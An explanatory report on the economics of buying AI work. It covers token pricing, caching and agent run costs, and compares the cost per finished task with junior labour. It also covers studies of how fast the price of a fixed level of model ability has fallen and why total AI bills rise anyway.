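# The falling cost of AI compared with hiring people, and what a small budget can buy

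## How is AI work bought, and what is it compared with?

Large language models are AI systems that generate text, including computer code. Since about 2023, businesses have paid to use them for some of the work they used to give junior employees and freelancers, such as writing an advertisement, sending a first sales email or fixing a small fault in a program. Most of the models run on computers controlled by the companies that sell them, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The price of a given level of ability has fallen steeply, while wages for entry-level work have not. The two are hard to compare directly because people charge for their time and AI companies charge for the text their models process, while buyers want a finished piece of work.

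### Tokens and the bill

AI companies measure text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about four characters, or three quarters of a word, so a 1,500-word article is roughly 2,000 tokens. The count varies by language and by model, so a customer can be billed for different numbers of tokens when two models process the same paragraph.

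A list price has two main rates, both per million tokens. Input tokens are everything the customer sends, including attached documents and the earlier turns of a conversation. Output tokens are what the model generates, one at a time, which makes them more expensive to produce than input tokens are to process. For the Claude models listed in Anthropic's *Pricing*, an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

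Cached input is cheaper than ordinary input. Many requests open with the same text, such as a company's style guide or the code of a large program, and the provider can store the processed version and reuse it. Anthropic charges a quarter more than the ordinary input rate to store text for five minutes, then a tenth of that rate or less each time a request reuses it. Bellio (2026) points out in *The price of AI is not the cost of AI*, an article for IBM, that the discount is easily lost because a change anywhere in the stored text breaks the match from that point onward.

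Reasoning tokens push the other way. Many current models work through a problem in text that the customer never sees before they give an answer, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that these hidden tokens count as output. A 200-token reply that took 2,000 tokens of reasoning therefore goes on the bill as 2,200 tokens, eleven times what its length suggests. For one request:

> cost = uncached input × input price + cached input × cached price + (reasoning + visible output) × output price

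The formula leaves out some charges and discounts. Anthropic charges separately for each web search and for the running time of agents it hosts, and it halves the token price for customers who can wait for results. In Anthropic's example, an hour of coding uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. Output makes up less than a quarter of the tokens but about half of the bill. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total bill drops by about a quarter.

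### A chat answer and an agent's run

In a chat, the customer asks, the model answers, and the customer decides what to do next. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools. Bellio describes a developer who asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent searches the code, looks up documentation, writes a patch and runs a test. When the test fails, it fetches more material and tries again. The developer's one request led the agent to make many, each of which included the whole history of the run so far.

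Reprocessing the history at every step accounts for most of the tokens. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. After 30 steps the history is only 30,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 30,000 tokens of input, or 465,000 in all. Doubling the number of steps would nearly quadruple that total.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 real software faults. The average run used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. The chats covered a different set of problems, so the ratio doesn't show the extra cost of having an agent do the same job. In their cost breakdown for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the largest item was cached input, which is cheap per token but was used in very large volumes. Output probably makes up a larger share of the bill on Anthropic's newest models,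 where cached text costs a twentieth or a fortieth of the input rate, compared with a tenth on Sonnet 4.5.

Nobody knows in advance how long a run will be. With the same model and the same fault, the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used thirty times as many tokens as another. When Bai and colleagues asked models to estimate their own token use, their estimates were too low. Buyers still have some control. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that for some coding tasks a carefully written specification substantially reduces spending on tokens, and that a cheap trial can help predict what a new task will cost.

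### Three ways to pay

How a customer buys AI determines who pays the extra cost when a run takes longer than expected or the customer turns out to be a heavy user.

With a **subscription**, the customer pays a flat monthly fee per person for a limited amount of use. Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, examined the public price pages of the 50 companies on a *Forbes* list of leading AI firms and found subscriptions in 16 of the 29 offerings whose pricing model was public. Another 23 published no pricing, so subscriptions are the most common public model but may not be the most common in private contracts.

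Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, argues that the seller of such a plan is in the position of an insurer. Everyone on a plan pays the same premium, and the fees of light users cover the heavy ones. The seller's exposure to any one subscriber is the smaller of two numbers, what that subscriber uses and the cap. Above the cap, some sellers stop the service until the quota resets, some switch the customer to a weaker model, and some charge for the excess. Heavy use is thus the seller's problem up to the cap, and beyond it the customer loses time, quality or money. The pooling can be very uneven. Gomes cites a subscriber whose software was sending its requests through a metered account by mistake, and whose two days of use came to at least nine times the monthly fee. (That is at posted rates, which are higher than the company's own cost of serving him.)

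With **metered use**, the customer's software sends requests to the model through an API, a connection between programs, and the customer pays for each token. The customer pays almost nothing in a quiet month but bears the full cost of heavy use, including runs that fail. Gupta found that OpenAI and Anthropic charge a prepaid balance, while six other suppliers of models or computing send a bill afterwards. A prepaid balance limits how much a runaway agent can spend, unless the customer has switched on automatic top-ups.

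**Running an open-weight model.** Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. There is no charge per token, but the user pays for the hardware, the electricity and someone to keep it all working, according to Digital Matters' *AI Costs, Explained* (2026), a guide for small organisations. Heavy use adds little to the cost until the machine is full, and then jobs have to queue. Light use is a risk for the buyer because an idle machine costs nearly as much as a busy one, and the guide concludes that hardware rarely pays off for a small team. Firms can also rent open-weight models from a hosting company and pay by the token.

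Many products mix these forms, such as a monthly seat with metered extras. A few sellers charge only for a result, so they pay for failed attempts themselves. Gupta found this pricing in only one of the 52 offerings from the *Forbes* companies, and elsewhere only in customer service, where both sides can agree on whether a query has been resolved.

### The work on the other side of the comparison

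Entry-level marketing, sales and programming are the three kinds of work at issue.

*Market Research Analysts and Marketing Specialists*, an entry in the US government's occupation database, O*NET OnLine, describes people who research markets, gather information on competitors and prices, plan campaigns, and analyse web traffic to improve a firm's position in search results. The entry includes senior staff, and a junior's work leans more towards production. Juniors write copy for advertisements, emails and product pages, produce images (often the same one in six sizes), set up campaigns on advertising platforms with an audience, budget and dates, and report regularly on what the campaigns brought in.

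A junior salesperson looks for prospects (companies that might buy, and the right person to approach in each), contacts them by email or telephone, and does a lot of following up with people who don't reply. Anyone who shows interest usually goes to a more senior colleague. A junior programmer fixes small faults, writes tests (short programs that check whether other code behaves as intended) and builds simple websites.

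These tasks differ in how quickly a buyer can tell good work from bad. Automated tests can reject a faulty fix within minutes, though a fix that passes may still be poor. Judging advertising copy takes a reader who knows the product. A list of prospects may be full of people who have changed jobs, and the firm finds out when its emails bounce. People have to be paid to do all this checking. Digital Matters considers it the largest AI cost in most small organisations' budgets. That is a practitioner's judgment, not a measurement, but it explains why a fair comparison includes the cost of review.

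### Why compare tasks and not jobs

Economists have treated occupations as bundles of tasks since work by David Autor and colleagues in 2003. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) explains that this is because technologies affect occupations only through their tasks. The content of a job can change a great deal while its title and share of employment stay the same. In the standard model, which *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises, a firm compares the unit cost of doing each task with labour and with capital, then chooses the cheaper option. Comparing by task is also practical because AI models are priced per token and people are paid salaries, but the cost of a completed task, such as repairing a bug, can be compared directly.

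The choice of unit can affect an estimate more than anything else. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) gives a well-known example from before the current models. Frey and Osborne rated 702 American occupations as wholes and put 47% of them at high risk of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn later analysed tasks instead, allowing for the variety of work within each occupation, and their estimates for countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, were 9–14%.

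Comparing costs by task can mislead because tasks differ in length and importance. An AI that can do four of a marketer's five tasks saves little if the fifth takes up most of her week. The standard model also assumes that a firm needs every task done before it has anything to sell. Cheap code, for example, is of limited use until someone has agreed with the client what the website is for. A low cost for one task therefore shows what a firm could save on that task, but not whether it can do without the worker.

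### Four quantities that people confuse

**Price per token** is the list price, which is the easiest figure to look up but a poor guide to what work costs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared eight reasoning models in pairs on nine sets of tasks, and in 21.8% of the comparisons the model with the lower list price cost more. The paper's revised version used twelve sets of tasks, including some for agents, and the figure rose to 32%. The main cause was the difference in how many reasoning tokens the models used. On one competition mathematics problem, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both got the right answer, but Gemini generated 12,335 output tokens to GPT-5.2's 1,023 and cost two and a half times as much, despite its much lower rates.

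**The price of a fixed ability**, or quality-adjusted price, is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a set level of performance from any model. New models can lower this price but not raise it, as long as sellers keep offering the old models without charging more for them. A buyer who switches to the most capable model every year is buying a different level of performance each time, so the price they pay may never fall.

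**Cost per attempt** is what one run at a task costs, whether or not it succeeds.

**Cost per finished task** is the expected cost of an acceptable result. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, supply the core of it: divide the cost per attempt by the success rate. A model that costs 10 cents a try and succeeds a quarter of the time costs 40 cents per correct answer, and one that never succeeds has an infinite cost. They then set this against what a human expert would charge for the same problem. The division assumes that attempts are independent and that spotting the correct one is free. At work it isn't, so the review cost has to go in:

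> cost per finished task = (cost per attempt + review cost) ÷ success rate

The assumption that attempts are independent is often wrong too. A model fails some tasks every time, and retrying them only adds to the bill. If the firm allows one attempt and then hands failures to a person, the expected cost is the cost of the attempt, plus the cost of the review, plus the person's cost multiplied by the failure rate.

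The four quantities diverge in this example, which uses invented numbers. A firm uses an agent to fix bugs, retries until a fix is good, and spends $10 of a developer's time checking each attempt. In the second year, it switches to a newer model that charges half as much per token, uses four times as many tokens, and succeeds more often. By then, a new small model matches the first year's success rate for a fifth of that year's cost.

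| Quantity | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, model in use | $10 | $5 |
| Price of year-one ability (one attempt, 50% success) | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Cost per attempt, model in use | $1.00 (100,000 tokens) | $2.00 (400,000 tokens) |
| Success rate, model in use | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per finished task | $22 | $15 |

The firm now pays twice as much for AI per attempt, but each bug fix costs about a third less. If it had chosen the small model instead, each attempt would have cost 20 cents and each finished fix $20.40. The price of the same AI ability would have fallen by 80%, but the firm would have saved only 7% per fix, because nearly all of the money went to the developer who checked the AI's work.

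## How fast has the price of a given level of AI ability fallen?

In that example, the price of year-one ability fell by 80%, or five-fold, in a year. The example was fictional, but the rate was realistic, since recent studies that hold ability fixed mostly find that the price falls between three-fold and ten-fold a year. The best model's price per token has fallen much less since 2023, and has risen a lot since 2025.

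### List prices since GPT-4

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives lower input prices for later models: $10 for GPT-4 Turbo, $5 for GPT-4o and $2 for GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025. In October 2025, GPT-5 cost $1.25 for input and $10 for output, according to The Rogue Marketing's pricing guide, *OpenAI API Updates and Pricing October 2025*.

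Then the price of OpenAI's leading model went back up. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol launched in June 2026 at $5 and $30, the same as the model it replaced. OpenAI cut it to $4 and $20 in August. In early September it launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, which is 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's price table.

| Date | OpenAI model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
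|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 | $60 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 | $30 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 | $15 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, after a cut | $4 | $20 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |

Anthropic made the first of the November cuts on 9 November, when it released Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI matched both rates eight days later with GPT-6.2 Astra. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, notes that OpenAI's price for cached input fell further, from $1 to $0.40, which helps agents most.

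Over 44 months, the price of OpenAI's leading model fell by 73% for input but by only a third for output. GPT-6.2 Astra costs several times what GPT-5 did a year earlier. When Du fitted a steady decline to flagship prices up to March 2026, time explained about 3% of the variation.

Willison noted at the time that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, found that Astra at maximum effort cost about the same per coding task as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored two points higher, even though its launch price looked like a steep rise. The 20% price cut in November may understate how much the cost of a task fell. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI chose which tests to publish, but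 a saving that large is plausible for a model with fewer output tokens and a lower price for cached text.

Below the top tier, prices have dropped much faster. OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost $1 and $6 in June 2026. OpenAI cut that by 80% in July, and in September it released GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, according to Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. The input price had fallen ten-fold in three months. The mid-priced GPT-6 Sol came out on the same day at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Sol has kept its rates. In late 2026 a buyer could choose from a very wide range (the last three rows are September prices):

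| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra; Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol; Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google), until 31 December | $0.75 | $3.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off-peak hours | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

GPT-4's level of ability is now available at the low end of the prices in this table. Du notes that Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 per million input tokens in February 2025, outperformed GPT-4 on most benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The input price for this level of ability therefore fell 300-fold in less than two years.

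### Holding ability fixed

The simplest way to estimate a quality-adjusted price is to pick a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Epoch AI, a research group, did this in 2025 with six benchmarks. On one of them, a set of PhD-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 scored 33%. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, averaging input and output prices with input weighted three times as heavily. GPT-4 Turbo could match that score for $15 by November 2023, Claude 3 Haiku for 50 cents by March 2024, and a small model called Phi 4 for 12 cents by December 2024. Fitting a trend line to the logarithms of these prices gives a 40-fold fall per year.

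The method is easy to follow, but it doesn't account for how far a model scores above the bar. Phi 4 scored 53%, well above the bar, but is treated the same as a model that just reached it. Each trend also depends on a handful of models. And the bar can be low. Here, the questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

A regression can use models at every level of ability at once. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate this one separately for each benchmark:

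> log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + ε

The price on the left is what it costs to run the model through the whole benchmark, including any hidden reasoning.

The score is the share of questions the model gets right, and its logit is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). The logit gives more weight to points near the top, which are harder to gain. It rises by 0.2 when the score goes from 50% to 55%, and by 0.75 when the score goes from 90% to 95%. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more a buyer pays, on a given date, for a better score.

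The date, in years, is t. Its coefficient, β₂, matters most here because it measures the yearly change in log price at a fixed score. A β₂ of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year. The constant β₀ sets the starting level, and ε is the difference between a model's actual log price and the one predicted from its date and score.

Gundlach and colleagues took prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's listings from April 2024 to November 2025, using the cheapest provider of each model. The token counts came from Epoch AI. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. In the main analysis, they dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a cost-conscious buyer would have no reason to choose it.

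On the science questions, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On competition mathematics it fell 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9). The paper summarizes its results as a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. The third benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, tests models on repairing real software faults, and is the closest of the three to work that a firm would hire someone to do. The estimated fall on this benchmark is 4.7-fold a year, but only 13 data points remained after filtering, and the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may have fallen steeply or even risen modestly.

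Prices fell much faster at high levels of ability than at low ones. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their science score, the price fell 31-fold a year in the top band and only 1.7-fold in the bottom band. They suggest that techniques such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, have helped capable models more than weak ones. Another, simpler reason may be that the weakest models were already very cheap. For a business, the large savings have been on harder work, while simple jobs such as sorting emails have probably not become much cheaper to hand to an AI.

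(The cost of running whichever model was best at the time went the other way, rising 3- to 18-fold a year in the same study.)

### Why the fall comes through new models

Benchmarks measure what models can do but give little information about what people buy. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) studied purchases in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. Their data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use models from nearly every major company through a single connection, paying the companies' posted prices plus a small fee. The paper uses weekly sales and prices from February 2024 to October 2026 to build three price indexes.

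The first is a hedonic index, a tool that economists also use for computers and houses. It comes from a regression of each model's list price on its ability, its speed, how much text it can take in at once, whether it reasons before answering and whether it is open-weight. The regression also has a separate term for each week. Because the other terms account for differences between models, the weekly terms show how the price of a model with fixed characteristics changed. That price fell by 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold, and halved every six to seven months.

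The second index, the average price buyers paid per token, fell by only 17% a year. Buyers could have kept the same level of ability and paid far less, but most evidently bought better models instead.

The third index tracks week-to-week price changes for models already on sale. With all models weighted equally, it fell by 14% a year. With heavily used models given more weight, it rose by about 11% a year, because the prices of two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, went up after initial promotions. In any given week, only 3.5% of models had a change in list price.

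Almost all of the fall in the price of ability came from new models that offered more for the money. Sellers have good reasons to leave the prices of old models alone. A model's trained parameters largely determine how much computing it needs, and they stay the same after release, whereas a new model can reach the same score with a fraction of the parameters. Customers who have built a model into their software are also slow to switch, so a late price cut mostly gives a discount to people who would have stayed anyway. Zhang and colleagues include this slowness in their account of pricing, in which a company sets its price once, at launch.

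Customers do eventually switch models. The leading models in the data lost half their revenue share within about twelve weeks of becoming established, mostly to newer models from rival companies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, and its price never changed. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

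A small firm that sets up a process around one model and leaves it running will therefore see almost none of the fall in prices. To benefit, it has to keep switching models, and each time someone has to check that the new one does the job. It will eventually have to switch anyway, because companies typically stop serving a model after about sixteen months.

There were notable exceptions in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI cut the prices of models it was already selling. 凤凰网's *多家美企密集宣布：降价* (2026), a Chinese news report, counted two rounds of cuts in less than a month. Zhang and colleagues' data include those months, and the cuts were too few to change the overall pattern. A bigger limitation is that OpenRouter's customers are developers who like being able to switch. The data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, and these companies probably change models more slowly.

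### What made the same ability cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in price into the effects of hardware, competition and algorithms. For hardware, they use an earlier estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing drops by 30% a year, a 1.43-fold improvement. For competition, they compare open-weight models with other models. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. If the prices of other models fell faster than open-weight prices, shrinking profit margins are a likely reason. They attribute the remaining fall, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms, a category that includes better training data and more efficient designs.

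On the science questions, the paper's estimates multiply out as follows:

> 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.43 (hardware) × 1.15 (competition) ≈ 5.3

Because these factors multiply together, the fair way to divide up the fall is by their logarithms, which gives algorithms about 70% of it, hardware 21% and competition 9%. The mathematics benchmark gives almost the same figure for algorithms, 3.3-fold, but a much larger one for competition, 2.5-fold. The shares are then 48% for algorithms, 15% for hardware and 37% for competition. The estimate of the 'algorithms' factor therefore looks fairly solid, but the contribution of competition could be small or large.

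The split also depends on assumptions that are hard to check. The companies that host open-weight models also compete with one another, and any resulting fall in their margins would be counted as algorithmic progress. If closed models improved faster for technical reasons, the difference would be counted as competition. Du's decomposition, which uses a different method, attributes the whole decline to software and design. Hardware is not the main cause in either analysis.

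The algorithmic part includes several kinds of improvement. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, an article for the venture capital firm a16z, Appenzeller (2024) observes that a model with one billion parameters could by then outperform one with 175 billion from three years earlier, largely because developers had learned to train small models on far more text. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of the previously usual 16 makes the same chip at least four times as productive. Some models also use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, which Du counts as an 18-fold saving in computation.

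The clearest sign of competition is that some prices have fallen suddenly. In early 2025, when OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $15 per million input tokens, DeepSeek released a rival, R1, at $0.55. Du argues that no firm could profitably sell at $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive, so much of o1's price must have been margin. That follows only if DeepSeek was covering its costs. Du also finds a break in the price trend in May 2024, when GPT-4o and a very cheap DeepSeek model both appeared, and dates the start of serious price competition to that month. The statistical support for the exact date is weaker than it looks, because the test compares many dates and selects the one that fits best.

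Both lower engineering costs and competition drove the 2026 price cuts. OpenAI told Franzen's publication, VentureBeat, that more efficient serving and caching had allowed it to lower prices for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. But OpenAI also cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% five weeks after launch, without changing the model. Woolf reproduces an OpenAI chart on which Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro without the cut. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other in September. This timing also suggests competition, because the two companies' engineering costs are unlikely to have fallen on the same day.

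### Why the estimates run from 3-fold to 900-fold

Some studies report a percentage fall, others a multiple and others a halving time. A fall of 71% leaves 29% of the price, and 1 ÷ 0.29 is about 3.4, so it is a 3.4-fold fall. In the same unit, the main estimates are:

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, fastest trend | Cheapest model above a score, per token | 2024 | 900-fold (99.9%) |
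| Epoch AI, median trend | Same | 2021–2025 | 50-fold (98%) |
| Epoch AI, slowest trend | Same | Within 2021–2025 | 9-fold (89%) |
| Appenzeller | Cheapest model above a score, per token | 2021–2024 | 10-fold (90%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | Best-value models, per benchmark run | 2024–2025 | 11.7-fold (91%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science | Same | 2024–2025 | 5.3-fold (81%) |
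| Gundlach and colleagues, science | All models, per benchmark run | 2024–2025 | 3.8-fold (73%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, fixed ability | Models weighted by use, per token | 2024–2026 | 3.4-fold (71%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, price paid | Average of all paid use, per token | 2024–2026 | 1.2-fold (17%) |

Epoch AI's and Appenzeller's figures are the oldest and still the most quoted. Appenzeller took MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and followed the cheapest model that scored at least 42. The price was $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in November 2021 and 6 cents for a small Llama model three years later, a 1,000-fold fall. At a score of 83, roughly GPT-4's level, the price fell 62-fold in 20 months, or about 12-fold a year. (a16z invests in AI companies, though its estimate turned out to be one of the more cautious ones.)

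The 900-fold figure needs the most care. In Epoch AI's data, it comes from the trend for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, where the line passes through four models released between May and December 2024. The lowest price for that level fell from $7.50 to 12 cents, about 60-fold, in seven months. Extending that slope to a full year gives 900-fold, a larger fall than buyers actually saw. The last point on the line is Phi 4 again, which is also the last and cheapest point in nine of the 21 trends. If that small model did better on tests than it would at real work, those nine trends would overstate the fall in price. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to benchmarks, deliberately or not.

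The choice of period makes a large difference even within one study. When Epoch AI dropped the data from before 2024, its median price fall rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found much slower falls between April 2024 and November 2025, which overlaps with the fastest part of Epoch AI's data, so the period can't fully explain the difference between the two studies. They had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, which makes their trends less dependent on any one unusually cheap model.

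Epoch AI measured the price per token and left out reasoning models, because they use many more tokens and would have made the comparison misleading. That was reasonable in early 2025, but it excludes the kind of model that later became standard. Epoch AI also compared price per token with price per evaluation on six trends. Where the two differed most, the price fell 400-fold per token but 200-fold per evaluation. Zhang and colleagues' index is also per token, and it accounts for whether a model reasons but not for how long.

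The estimated rate of decline also depends on the test. Gundlach and colleagues' figures for science and mathematics differ by a factor of two. They also cite Erol and colleagues' finding that the cost per correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year on another.

The estimates also differ in whose purchases they count. Tracking the cheapest adequate model measures the price for a buyer who switches as soon as something better appears. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the estimated fall shrank from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold on science and from 4.7-fold to 1.6-fold on software faults. Zhang and colleagues weighted by actual use and found a 3.4-fold fall. More recent estimates are generally lower than early ones, but the methods differ in so many ways that this is weak evidence that the fall has slowed.

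For ordinary office work, a 3- to 5-fold price drop each year is probably the safest assumption. It fits the estimates that cover the whole market, and it doesn't depend on the buyer changing models every month. If a fixed amount of work took $100 of AI use in late 2024, it would cost about $8 two years later at Zhang and colleagues' rate, about $3.50 at Gundlach and colleagues' rate for science questions, and 4 cents at Epoch AI's median rate. The difference between $8 and 4 cents may hardly matter compared with a person's wages.

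## Why do AI bills rise while prices fall?

In that calculation, $8 buys the same amount and quality of work as $100 did two years earlier. Most customers have since changed how much work they buy and the quality they expect. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an index from the data firm Silicon Data in which the price of a token has dropped by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models has doubled since late 2025.

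A bill is three numbers multiplied together:

> AI bill = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

Rogelberg also reports an estimate by the consultancy Bain that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number of tokens consumed grew by 450%, to 5.5 times the earlier level. At half the price per token, that makes the bill 2.75 times as large. These figures don't show how much of the growth came from longer tasks and how much from more tasks, so the example below uses invented numbers for each that give the same total.

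| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 | × 0.5 |
| Tokens per task | 200,000 | 500,000 | × 2.5 |
| Tasks per month | 1,000 | 2,200 | × 2.2 |
| Cost per task | $2.00 | $2.50 | × 1.25 |
| Monthly bill | $2,000 | $5,500 | × 2.75 |

The bill has nearly tripled, but the cost per task has risen by only a quarter. The rest of the increase paid for 1,200 extra tasks a month. If the firm had kept its old workload and its old way of doing each task, it would now pay $1,000.

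Economists often cite the Jevons paradox here. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had soared even though the Watt steam engine used coal more efficiently. When the price of something halves, spending on it rises only if people buy more than twice as much, and Bain's 5.5-fold growth is far above that. Low prices don't explain all of that growth, though. The models of late 2025 could do work that those of late 2024 couldn't, and some employers were pushing their staff to use them.

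The price customers pay per token doesn't always fall, either. ITPro reports that the average in one token price index was above $2 per million tokens in June 2026 and 99 cents by 5 September. An average like this rises when buyers move to more expensive models, even if no seller has raised a price.

### The cost of always using the best model

Some of the growth in tokens per task comes from buying better models. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of running whichever model held the record on each of three benchmarks. That cost rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year in the same data.

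Prices fall for matching an earlier score, while the best model available gets more expensive to run. Suppose the best model of year one costs $1 to run through a test. A year later, at the low end of both ranges, a cheaper model reaches the same score for 20 cents, and the new best model costs $3. A customer who was happy with last year's score saves 80%, while one who always wants the best model pays three times as much for a higher score.

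The models with the highest test scores cost more because they tend to be larger and to reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues describe a case in which the price of running a model falls 10-fold, but scoring one more percentage point takes 100 times as much computation, so setting the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one did. In an extreme example, OpenAI's o3 at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per task on the ARC-AGI test.

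Progress depended more on higher spending in some subjects than in others. On the science questions, scores improved only about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test fixed. On the mathematics and bug-fixing tests, holding cost fixed removed less than a fifth of the improvement. They suggest that reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, raised scores on those two tests without directly making the models more expensive to run. That would benefit firms that want bugs fixed, but the software sample is very small.

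The 3- to 18-fold range is even less certain, because it is based on only five to seven record holders per benchmark. Even the narrowest record counts, so a model that gains one point at ten times the cost pushes the trend up, although most buyers would sensibly ignore it.

### What a task cost in 2026

More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs each model through a set of tests called the Intelligence Index. In June 2026, it began to publish a cost per task, the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks. This is a cost per attempt, since failures count the same as successes. The tasks range from exam questions to long office projects, so the average doesn't correspond to any particular job.

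The company revises the index often, and costs from different versions aren't comparable. GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-sized model, cost 55 cents per task in July and $1.40 in September, when the index included harder work for agents. The cost per task for GPT-5.6 Luna only fell from 21 cents to 18 cents, even though OpenAI had cut the model's price by 80% in between. At July prices, the September tasks would have cost about 90 cents each with Luna.

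| Index version | Model, at its highest effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 (June–July) | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $3.25 |
| 4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.78 |
| 4.1 | GPT-5.5 | 55 | $0.99 |
| 4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | $0.55 |
| 4.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.21 |
| 4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 |
| 4.3 (September) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | $7.63 |
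| 4.3 | GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 |
| 4.3 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | $1.40 |
| 4.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | $0.25 |
| 4.3 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 38 | $0.18 |

Both of Gundlach and colleagues' trends appear in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launch. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) shows that GPT-5.6 Sol scored four points more than GPT-5.5 and cost 5% more. Terra, which OpenAI released alongside Sol, matched GPT-5.5's score for 44% less. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also scored four points more than Claude Opus 4.8, but cost 83% more per task.

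The September figures show how much token use can affect the cost of a task. Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same list price and the same score, but Fable 5.1 cost more than twice as much per task. It generated about 78,000 output tokens per task, compared with about 27,000 for Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Astra's list price was 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cost only about 60% more per task because it used fewer tokens.

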